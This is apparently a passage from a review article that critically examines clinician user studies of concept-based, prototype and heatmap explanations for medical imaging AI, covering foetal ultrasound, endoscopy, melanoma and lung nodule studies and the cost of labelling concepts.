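*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) includes an example of an expert check, though for a model that retrieves medical text. Five medical experts read the descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, and one passage per feature is too few to show that any particular description is right.

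Suppose an expert checks a feature by looking at ten scans in which it is strongly active and ten in which it is not. At the 30 seconds per image assumed earlier, this takes ten minutes. Checking all 16,384 features of a dictionary as large as Bouzid and colleagues' would take about 2,700 hours. If a developer first ranks the features by their effect on the diagnosis, checking only the top 20 would take three hours and 20 minutes.

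This is far less than the 42 hours needed to find 100 positive films for a single rare concept, because the algorithm has already gathered the likely positives. But a name looks more accurate than it is when the expert checks only the images that activate the feature most strongly. To learn how often the "chest drain" feature misses a drain, the expert also has to read images in which it is weak or inactive, and this takes as many images as checking a text prompt. *Transferable Named Sparse Features* takes its names from expert annotations of prostate tissue, so that project still needed the full expert labeling.

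The developer also gives up control over the list of concepts. Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023), in *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, mined unlabelled images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. They found five concepts related to disease (mild inflammation, severe inflammation, blood vessel changes, ulcers and polyps), as well as debris, intestinal fluid and the type of capsule. A gastroenterologist interested in a sixth sign of disease cannot request it. Vats and colleagues present the result as a first dictionary that people can refine in much less time than it would take to build one from scratch.

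### What 51 studies with clinicians measured

Whether these explanations help clinicians is a separate question. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. They searched five databases up to November 2025, found 5,687 unique records and included 51 studies. At the last stage, they rejected 90 papers that lacked such an evaluation.

Of the 51 studies, 37 tested attribution methods, which are mostly heatmaps. One of these methods, Grad-CAM, appeared in 20 studies. Eleven studies tested example-based methods and six tested concept-based ones. A few tested other kinds, and some tested more than one kind.

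The studies were typically small, with a median of 10 participants and a range of 1 to 118. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, which adds up to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The table counts only studies that set out to measure the outcome in question.

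| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for diagnosis overstate what explanations achieved, because some studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. For example, in a study by Jin and colleagues that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions the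 neurosurgeons changed after seeing it were changes for the worse.

High ratings for trust and usefulness are weak evidence too. A clinician may trust a model more when it is wrong. Yet 21 of the 51 studies only had specialists inspect the explanations or fill in questionnaires. In a study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The added detail made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, but did not significantly change trust.

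Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by deliberately including wrong predictions to see whether clinicians would follow them. Two had negative results, Rezaeian and colleagues' study and one in which ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time. The review reports that those ten followed it even on deliberately misclassified cases. The two studies with positive results used designs meant to slow the clinician down. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The six studies are too small and too different in design to show which type of explanation is safest.

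Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based methods look more promising than heatmaps, but there is very little evidence that this holds for prototypes. The largest example-based study tested counterfactual images. Its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood and trusted these images more than two kinds of heatmap. Only two of the 51 studies used ProtoPNet, and in one of them, six clinicians became more confident in both the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

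### Does the price of labels decide the method?

The counts of 37 studies of attribution methods and six of concept methods are consistent with teams avoiding concept explanations because of the labels they need. Innani and colleagues make this argument for pathology. Vats and colleagues give a similar reason for their own choice, which is that clear examples of a medical concept are not always available.

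But the counts do not prove it, because heatmaps have other advantages that would make them popular even if concept labels were free. Grad-CAM works on many existing networks without retraining, the software is easy to get, and anyone can see a bright patch on a scan. The review also counts what researchers showed to clinicians, which may differ from what they built or would have preferred to build.

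Prototypes are the best evidence that label cost is not the only thing affecting which explanations developers choose. They need no concept labels, yet they are rarer in the review than concept methods. In Shi and colleagues' ultrasound collection, 79 of 387 studies mainly used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, and only three used prototypes or concepts. A prototype model has to be trained from the start, so developers may prefer explanations they can add to a finished model. TCAV, which also works on a finished model, accounts for three of the review's concept studies.

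A stronger test would compare specialties. If labels are the main obstacle, concept explanations should be more common in dermatology, which already has concept-labeled datasets such as SkinCon and derm7pt, than in fields without them. It would be even simpler to ask developers why they chose a method, which neither review did.

### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

Nicolson and colleagues chose a prototype model partly because it needs no predefined concept labels and partly because it offers more detail than a heatmap. They then tested whether it helped nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimate gestational age from ultrasound images of the foetal head.

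Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. Here they had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do. They estimated the age in 65 images on their own, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and its prototypes. At least 24 hours separated the stages.

The clinicians' average error fell significantly, from 23.5 days without help to 15.7 days with the model's predictions (*p* = 0.008). Adding explanations brought it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant change (*p* = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its answers.

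The published *p*-value treats the two stages as if different people had taken part. Comparing each clinician with themselves is more sensitive, and the study lists all ten changes in error:

| Change in error after adding explanations | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Better by 5.9 to 7.1 days | 3 |
| Better by 0.2 to 2.8 days | 3 |
| Worse by 0.4 to 1.2 days | 2 |
| Worse by 4.4 to 4.6 days | 2 |

The average improvement was 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations could have a useful benefit or do a small harm. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

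To measure how far the clinicians relied on the model, the team used the weight of advice:

(first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

A clinician who estimates 28 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 32 and changes to 30 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, again not a significant change. Nicolson and colleagues also counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not move towards a worse one. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases with predictions and 69.2% with explanations. With explanations, under-reliance (ignoring a better estimate) was more common than over-reliance (following a worse one).

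Trust did not rise either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Participants' willingness to use such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it, a statistically significant drop.

The clinicians who said the explanations helped tended to be those whose estimates improved. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong link. The clinicians' comments suggest why some struggled. One could not understand why the prototypes came from foetuses of completely different ages. Another wrote that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the frontal bone, while the test image was in a different position. The method did not require anyone to label parts of the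 skull in advance, and this clinician was trying to identify them during the reading.

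## What clinicians say about concept explanations

A concept explanation names the finding, whereas the foetal-age prototypes left clinicians to work it out. Researchers usually find out whether clinicians value this by asking them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that people in earlier user studies judged concept explanations informative, adequate and easy to interpret. Not all of those people were clinicians, though, and some teams that build medical concept models have yet to ask any. Rafferty and colleagues, for instance, say that having radiologists formally evaluate XpertCausal's explanations is an important next step.

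### Feedback on foetal growth scans

*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of clinicians on concept explanations. Late in pregnancy, clinicians measure the foetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone by ultrasound to estimate its weight. Each measurement needs a correctly aligned view, known as a standard plane, and an international guideline sets the criteria for these views. The study's model checks whether an image meets the criteria.

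The model is a concept bottleneck model with an extra stage. One network outlines the anatomical structures in the image. Three more networks score how clearly each structure shows, how symmetrical the view is, and whether a clinician could place the measuring markers correctly. The program also calculates two concepts from the outlines, the structure's angle and how much of the image it fills. A final network uses all the concept scores to classify the image as a standard or non-standard view of one of the three body parts, or as something else.

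The clinician sees the outlines and the concept scores, and can zoom in before measuring if the magnification score is low. The explanation therefore serves as practical advice, so favourable ratings of it may not carry over to a model that explains a diagnosis.

Forty-six clinicians from six hospitals in eastern Denmark each reviewed 12 example images of varying quality. For each image, they rated the outlines and the concept explanation separately as useful, not useful or neither. The table shows the number of "useful" votes.

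| Clinicians | Outlines | Concept explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 experts (foetal medicine specialists and sonographers) | 115 of 167 (68.9%) | 133 of 166 (80.1%) |
| 18 obstetricians | 168 of 216 (77.8%) | 167 of 215 (77.7%) |
| 14 trainees | 116 of 168 (69.0%) | 112 of 168 (66.7%) |
| All 46 | 399 of 551 (72.4%) | 412 of 549 (75.0%) |

Ud Din and colleagues quote both totals in separate passages of their review, 72.4% for the outlines and 75% for the concept explanations. Both are shares of votes, so the 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the clinicians liked the concept explanations. The discussion section of the original paper gives slightly different figures, 74.5% and 74.3%, without explaining them, but the vote counts support the figures in the table.

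Overall, the concept explanations received only 13 more "useful" votes than the outlines, which is a weak reason to prefer them. The gap was wider among the experts. Perhaps an expert learns little from an outline around a bone they can already see, but the published results don't include the experts' reasons. Bashir and colleagues write that obstetricians were more likely than the other groups to find both types useful. That matches the votes on the outlines, but experts found the concept explanations useful slightly more often than obstetricians did.

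Trainees were the least enthusiastic about the concept explanations, although they seem to have the most to gain from advice. Bashir and colleagues caution that people may find feedback useful without benefiting from it. Clinicians also tended to give lower ratings when the image was poor, which is when they most need to know what to fix.

The model's mistakes may be part of the reason. When two experts checked its output on 120 images, they agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the concept explanations in 74.2%. The paper doesn't compare these judgements with the usefulness ratings, so it can't show whether clinicians also rated incorrect explanations as useful.

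The 46 clinicians were volunteers, who may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. They could not correct a concept score they disagreed with, and the team did not test whether the feedback led to better scans. The clinicians also did not rate a heatmap for comparison, and heatmaps can get good ratings too. In one survey covered by Ud Din and colleagues, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understanding and trust.

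### Five gastroenterologists and five displays

Storås and colleagues asked doctors to compare concept explanations with a heatmap. They sent a questionnaire to five experienced gastroenterologists who also knew about machine learning. The model to be explained classified images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal, and the doctors saw five displays:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- separate heatmaps for "polyp" and "instrument", made with concept relevance propagation (CRP)
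- a plot of TCAV scores for the same two concepts
- a prototype map, which places images close together if the model classified them for similar reasons and shows a typical image from each group
- a table of how much each concept mattered to each of those groups

The prototypes here are whole images that represent a group, unlike the matched patches in the foetal-age study.

| Display | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
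|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| CRP heatmaps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| TCAV scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Prototype map | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for model development | Positive |
| Prototype and concept table | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for model development | Positive |
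| Preferred | Grad-CAM | Prototype and concept table | Grad-CAM or CRP, depending on use | No explanations | Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together |

In the original study, only Doctor 2 chose a concept display alone, and Grad-CAM appears in three of the five preferences, more than any other method. These results don't support Ud Din and colleagues' report that the doctors explicitly preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones such as Grad-CAM.

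The doctors found Grad-CAM easy to interpret. They thought the CRP heatmaps contained more information, but several saw this as a drawback in the clinic. Doctor 3 would use Grad-CAM to detect a finding and CRP to characterise it. One doctor praised the TCAV plot as a good summary, while another found it too sparse. Doctor 4 did not want any explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists.

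Storås and colleagues concluded that the methods did not meet the requirements for clinical use. Five doctors are too few to show what gastroenterologists generally prefer, but their answers show that experienced specialists can disagree about the same displays. The layout may also have affected the results, since some doctors found the example images too small to examine in detail.

The doctors did see how the displays could help developers. On the prototype map, they noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate group. One doctor pointed out that computer tools often count one polyp as several when its appearance changes during a procedure. A developer could check for this fault by comparing the model's results for the same polyp before and after staining.

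Evidence from prostate MRI is more favourable to concept explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists rated heatmap-type methods poorly, mainly because the highlighted areas were in the wrong place. In a separate study, seven radiologists used interactive concept explanations for prostate MRI, with positive results for understanding and trust. The studies differed in design and readers, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference in results.

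### A well-liked explanation can be wrong

Three of the five gastroenterologists were positive about the TCAV plot, and one thought such scores could show whether a model uses the right patterns. In the plot, "polyp" had a significant effect and "instrument" did not, as a doctor would hope.

The CRP heatmaps contradicted the TCAV plot and indicated that instruments pushed the model towards "normal". Storås and colleagues tested this by cutting insertion tubes out of some images and pasting them into images without instruments. The model's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while its accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. Pasted tubes covering part of a polyp could explain some of the fall, but the pattern fits a model that associates tubes with normal images. Three of the five doctors disliked the CRP heatmaps, although the heatmaps had revealed this association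 and the TCAV plot had not.

Clinicians can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but not whether it accurately describes the model. A developer could test how much this affects their ratings by including some deliberately false explanations in a questionnaire. If clinicians rate these as highly as the real ones, the ratings mainly measure plausibility.

Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand a model's output, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in a study that Ud Din and colleagues describe. Asking clinicians to say what an explanation means, or to predict what the model will do with another image, would test comprehension more directly than asking whether the explanation is clear.

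Ratings of trust need similar caution, because explanations can increase trust without helping clinicians spot errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in the other two. In one of those two, 41 clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations about chemotherapy that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

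Ratings are still worth collecting. In the foetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, they tended to match the clinicians' actual improvement. A questionnaire can also quickly show that a display is confusing or lacks an important concept, so the developer can fix these problems before paying for a larger study.

### Fewer items, read faster

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology). Forty-four of the 46 said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues. This suggests explanations based on named findings would suit the way radiologists already talk to one another.

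Most respondents also wanted a model to base its predictions on relevant features (70% of residents and 86% of senior radiologists). The survey included only about 14 senior radiologists, so the gap could be due to chance. The question gave radiomics as an example of relevant features. Radiomics means numerical measurements of an image, such as texture statistics, and many have no name that a clinician would use. A radiologist who chose this answer was therefore not necessarily asking for concepts.

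When asked where machine learning would be most useful, radiologists in the survey most often chose managing workflow, doing routine and tedious diagnostic tasks, and flagging urgent findings. Very few chose help with rare or difficult cases. A detailed explanation might be worth reading for a puzzling scan, but on routine scans it could easily use up the time the model was supposed to save.

The gastroenterologists also repeatedly asked for information to be as simple as possible, and most wanted only one type of explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that trust was more likely to rise when explanations were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice. They describe interviews in which some doctors and pharmacists working in cancer care skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what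 they already thought. These interviews concerned drug prescriptions, but a radiologist with a long list of films to report has similar reasons to skip an explanation.

### More specific concepts cost more to label

The gastroenterology study also found a need for more specific concepts. Telling an endoscopist that the model detected a polyp adds little if the polyp is already in the middle of the screen. Concepts that describe the polyp's surface could help the doctor decide what kind of polyp it is. But more concepts would complicate the display, and there was concern that the explanations might become less accurate. One suggestion was to combine the CRP heatmaps into one picture with a different colour for each concept.

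A specific concept usually takes much more expert time to label than a general one. Public collections already contain images that experts have labelled as showing polyps. A reader making a probe set for "polyp" with 45 images on each side, as Storås and colleagues did, therefore only has to check 90 images. At the 30 seconds per image assumed earlier, this takes 45 minutes. If a particular surface pattern appears on 10% of polyps, a reader has to examine about 450 polyp images to find 45 examples. That takes nearly four hours, or more than 11 hours of combined time if three readers each examine every image.

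Bashir and colleagues report a rare measured time for a similar task, which gives a rough check on the 30-second figure. Their experts took 199 minutes to compare 300 pairs of scans, or about 40 seconds per pair. For each pair, they chose the better scan and checked both against the guideline. Labelling the 3,342 scans used to develop their model probably took much longer per image, because the labels included outlines of the anatomy.

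Specific concepts can also be hard to label even with a large budget, since specialists might disagree about a subtle surface pattern as often as some radiologists do about lobulation. Storås and colleagues note that sharper images would allow more detailed labels, so a developer may need to collect new images before labelling. Text prompts would avoid most of the labelling, but Ma and Gilhuijs's results suggest that prompts may fail on such fine features.

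Showing fewer concepts doesn't reduce the number that need labels either. A program can pick the most important concepts for each patient (ReCAP picks two on average), but these differ between patients, so the developer still needs labels, or a reliable substitute, for every concept on the list.

It is therefore better to ask clinicians which concepts would change what they do, and shorten the list accordingly, before labelling starts. The survey by Ketabi and colleagues took each participant 20 minutes on average, so asking five clinicians similar questions would take less than two hours in total.

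The most valuable question to ask clinicians is whether they need the rarest concept. Suppose a developer wants 45 examples of each of six surface patterns. Five of the patterns each appear on 10% of polyps, and the sixth appears on 2%. A reader takes 30 seconds to check an image for one pattern and three seconds more for each extra pattern, so checking for all six takes 45 seconds. The reader finds enough examples of the five common patterns after about 450 images, then has to check another 1,800 images for the rare pattern alone. The work takes about 21 hours in total, compared with just over five hours without the rare pattern.

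## Whether concept explanations improve diagnosis

A clinician who sees a concept explanation normally sees the model's prediction too, and the prediction alone can improve a diagnosis. Researchers therefore have to compare the same AI with and without the explanation to find out what the explanation adds.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Suppose a group of radiologists reads 200 chest films under three conditions:

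| What the radiologists see | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The film | 140 | 70% |
| The film and the model's prediction | 160 | 80% |
| The film, the prediction and a concept explanation | 162 | 81% |

Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points between the first and last conditions, and the prediction accounts for 10 of those points. A study that tested only those two conditions would attribute the whole gain to explainable AI.

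In *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* (Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues, 2022), 27 examiners judged 40 ultrasound videos unaided, then again with a chart and an abnormality score from an AI program. The program looks for named parts of the foetal heart in each frame, draws the results as a path on the chart, and calculates the score from the area inside the path. The average AUC rose from 0.966 to 0.975 for experts, from 0.829 to 0.890 for fellows and from 0.616 to 0.748 for residents. The study cannot separate the effects of the chart, the score and seeing the videos a second time. The score alone had an AUC of about 0.86, so the residents would have done better by copying it.

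Even a fair comparison can mislead if it reports only average accuracy. An explanation that makes a prediction more convincing will help when the prediction is right and do harm when it is wrong. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the overall change in accuracy is

*a* × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when the model is wrong).

Suppose an explanation adds 3 points when the model is right and subtracts 12 when the model is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the net effect is a gain of 1.5 points (2.7 − 1.2). If the same model is right only 70% of the time at another hospital, the result is a loss of 1.5 points.

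### Melanoma diagnosis with 116 clinicians

Chanda and colleagues trained their melanoma model on the dermatologists' annotations described earlier. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. Its explanation names the features, outlines where they appear and shows whether the evidence for them is strong. In a three-phase test, clinicians diagnosed 15 images (14 different lesions and one repeat) without help, then with the model's predictions, and finally with the predictions and explanations. At least two weeks separated the phases, and nobody told the clinicians that the images were the same each time.

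Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a clinician gets right. Predictions clearly improved it, from 66.2% without help to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought it to 73.2%, but this change was not significant (*p* = 0.34). Fifty-two clinicians did better with explanations, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The model had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images, so the clinicians would have done better on average by accepting every prediction.

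The explanations did make clinicians agree with the model slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 10.9 points higher). If the model was right on 81 of every 100 images, these figures work out roughly as follows:

| For every 100 images | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
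|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts a correct prediction | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Clinician rejects an incorrect prediction | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Total correct diagnoses | about 72 | about 73 |

Clinicians gained about 1.5 correct diagnoses per 100 images by accepting correct predictions more often, but lost about 0.9, more than half of that gain, by also accepting incorrect ones more often.

Confidence and trust improved more clearly than accuracy. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the model's diagnoses by 17.52%, both highly significant. The increases look much smaller on the clinicians' ten-point scales, where average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or around 3.5% in each case.

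The larger percentages probably come from calculating the percentage change for each image and then averaging. If one score rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (-50%), the average change is +25%, although the average score is still 3. The clinicians may also have become more confident because they were seeing the lesions for the third time.

Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the model more when its reasons matched their own. For images on which the clinician's diagnosis matched the model's, they compared the features the clinician had chosen in the first phase with those in the model's explanation. The correlation between the overlap in these features and trust was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust (measured by rank). The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi, for which the model often gave the "melanoma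 simulator" explanation that many clinicians rejected. Trust depended far more on whether the diagnoses matched, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't.

The model's warnings about uncertainty had no visible effect on trust either. In the explanation phase, clinicians' trust scores averaged 6.95 when the model had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had none.

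In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, seven radiologists rated concept explanations of prostate MRI favourably, but those ratings can't show whether they made better diagnoses.

### A second melanoma study, with eye tracking

The same research group later found a small improvement in accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the model's predictions and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions and explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

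Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight nevi, so changing one answer moves balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. An average gain of 2.8 points is slightly less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

Of the 76 dermatologists, 51 took part online while a webcam tracked their eyes, and their accuracy rose by 3.2 points. The other 25 wore an eye-tracking device, and their accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant in such a small group. The two estimates are similar enough that the second does not cast doubt on the first.

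The two melanoma studies also disagree less than they seem to, because a true effect of 1 or 2 points would fit both. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations, calculated from the published *p*-values, is roughly −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and 0.6 to 5 points in the 2025 study.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the later result was better. Their new model was more accurate (86.5% on images from the same sources), it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence or trust. But the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, so some of the gain could come from practice. The team cites evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled individual lesions, but they could still have become used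 to the task and the model.

The eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations, or brief pauses of the eyes on one spot, when they saw explanations. When they agreed with the model, they made 14.2 fixations per image with predictions alone and 16.7 with explanations. When they disagreed, they made 19.6 and 22.7. Fixations lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the extra looking took roughly a second per image. The team interprets the higher counts during disagreements as a sign of more mental effort, although eye tracking can't show what a person is thinking.

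The article doesn't report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions. This omission could matter at a new hospital, because the model's balanced accuracy fell to 76.9% on images from a clinic that supplied none of the training data.

### When the explained prediction is wrong

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists judged how likely 36 lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI were to be malignant, using predictions from a model called Proto-Caps. The researchers deliberately made half of the predictions wrong. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the prediction. For another 12, they also saw the model's scores for attributes such as spiculation and margin. For the last 12, they saw the scores and an example nodule, or prototype, from the training data for each attribute.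 These prototypes are easier to interpret than those in the foetal-age study, because each one illustrates a named attribute.

When the model's prediction was correct, the radiologists were most accurate with both attribute scores and prototypes. When it was incorrect, attribute scores made little difference to their accuracy, but adding prototypes reduced it. Their confidence in the model tended to rise with fuller explanations when its predictions were incorrect, but stayed about the same when they were correct.

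These results come from very few readings and were not tested for significance. If the correct and incorrect predictions were split evenly, each combination of display and correctness had only six nodules. Each display also used different nodules, so those shown with prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single slice without the rest of the scan or the patient's history, which may have made them more willing to follow the model. "Wrong" here means only that a prediction disagreed with the average of the LIDC-IDRI radiologists' ratings.

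The radiologists nevertheless liked the explanations. Five of the six said that the attribute scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Several valued the explanations as a reminder of the criteria they should check. Such a reminder could be useful even if the model is wrong, but a radiologist who treats the scores as facts could confirm the model's mistake.

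Clinicians also follow wrong AI advice when it comes without concept explanations. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis after a correct suggestion, and a 72% chance of an incorrect diagnosis after an incorrect one. Some could consult a heatmap and numerical information about what had influenced the suggestion, but diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the groups. Radiologists with this information often looked at the heatmap, sometimes before the suggestion, but seldom used the numbers. Clinicians may therefore ignore the part of an explanation that most resembles a list of concept scores.

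Stating how certain the model is may help. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists assessed suspicious breast findings. A heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heatmap combined with the model's certainty improved it by 2.8%. The certainty level also most influenced whether they changed a diagnosis. The result needs repeating because the study may have had only four readers, a number that fits the *p*-values of its correlations between personality and changed diagnoses. The result also differs from that of the 2024 melanoma study, where clinicians trusted uncertain predictions as much as certain ones. The melanoma model described its certainty in words attached to each feature, which may have been easier to overlook.

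### When clinicians correct the concepts

Koh and colleagues only simulated clinicians correcting a concept bottleneck model. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

Only one of the two experiments involved clinicians. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten skin photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had learned 22 concepts from SkinCon. Clinicians could move a slider for each concept between "absent" and "present", and the model then recalculated its diagnosis.

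On these photographs, the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and the model 70%. But all 12 clinicians had the concepts and sliders, so we can't tell from this experiment whether concept explanations helped. The six who also had heatmaps scored 81.7% and the other six scored 75.0%, but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance.

Seven clinicians made 93 changes using the sliders. These changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept predictions, but they mostly did not improve the model's diagnosis, and only 14 altered it at all. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the clinicians weight the same concepts differently. Some of the changes were not meant as corrections. The team classified 45 of the 93 as adjustments, which clinicians may make when they are unsure about a concept or want to see how the model responds.

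Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 81.8% of images when they left the sliders alone, but on only 65.6% when they moved one. Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that using the sliders helped clinicians avoid trusting the model too much. But the clinicians chose when to use the sliders, and probably did so when they already doubted the diagnosis. Assigning clinicians to use the sliders on randomly chosen images would show whether using them lowers agreement.

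The other experiment did include a group without explanations, but its 104 participants were mostly university staff and students playing blackjack. A model suggested each move, and some players also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time without concepts and 91.0% with them. With a deliberately weakened model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The team reports a significant benefit (*p* = 0.042), but used a one-tailed test, which can detect only improvement. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

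Blackjack also suits concept explanations unusually well, because the card values contain everything a player needs to work out the best move and anyone can check them at a glance. Skin concepts are harder for a dermatologist to check, and they may leave out something important about the lesion.

### Experienced and inexperienced clinicians

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) benefited slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.20). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group with the AI's predictions alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations.

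One possible reason is that a clinician needs to know the vocabulary to check an explanation. An experienced dermatologist who reads "pseudopods at the lesion margin" can look for finger-like projections and reject the claim if there are none. A beginner may be unable to judge the claim and might do better with the prediction alone.

The 2025 study found no such relationship between experience and benefit (correlation −0.08). However, it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, while clinicians in the earlier study reported how often they used dermoscopy. Someone can work in dermatology for ten years and seldom use dermoscopy. The mammography experiment also found no significant difference in diagnostic error between radiologists with different levels of experience.

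Other results seem to favour beginners, but they measure something else. In Sakai and colleagues' study, residents improved far more than experts, but this was the combined effect of the chart and the score, and the experts had almost no room to improve. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) state their main finding in the title *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The word "correct" matters because less experienced doctors may also find it harder to recognise incorrect advice. Three of Gallée and colleagues' six radiologists thought explanations would help beginners, but they also warned that beginners might rely on the model too much.

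A developer should therefore test the people who will use the system. If they are general practitioners, results from dermatologists may not apply, and a short lesson on the concepts could change how well the explanations work.

### Where the concepts came from

Proto-Caps, Furby and colleagues' skin model, and the models in the two melanoma studies all learned their concepts from expert labels, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer used text prompts instead.

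The closest evidence on text-derived concepts is Agarwal and colleagues' word-list experiment, but its participants were untrained and had no prediction or explanation for the image they were viewing. A clinician with a prediction who already knows what melanomas look like is in a very different position.

A text-derived explanation would probably name the wrong concept more often, and the effect on diagnosis is hard to predict. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses melanoma but names a blue-white veil that isn't there. A careful dermatologist may notice the mistake and reject the correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis were wrong, noticing the same mistake could help the dermatologist reject it. None of the melanoma or lung studies reports accuracy separately for explanations with correct and incorrect concepts.

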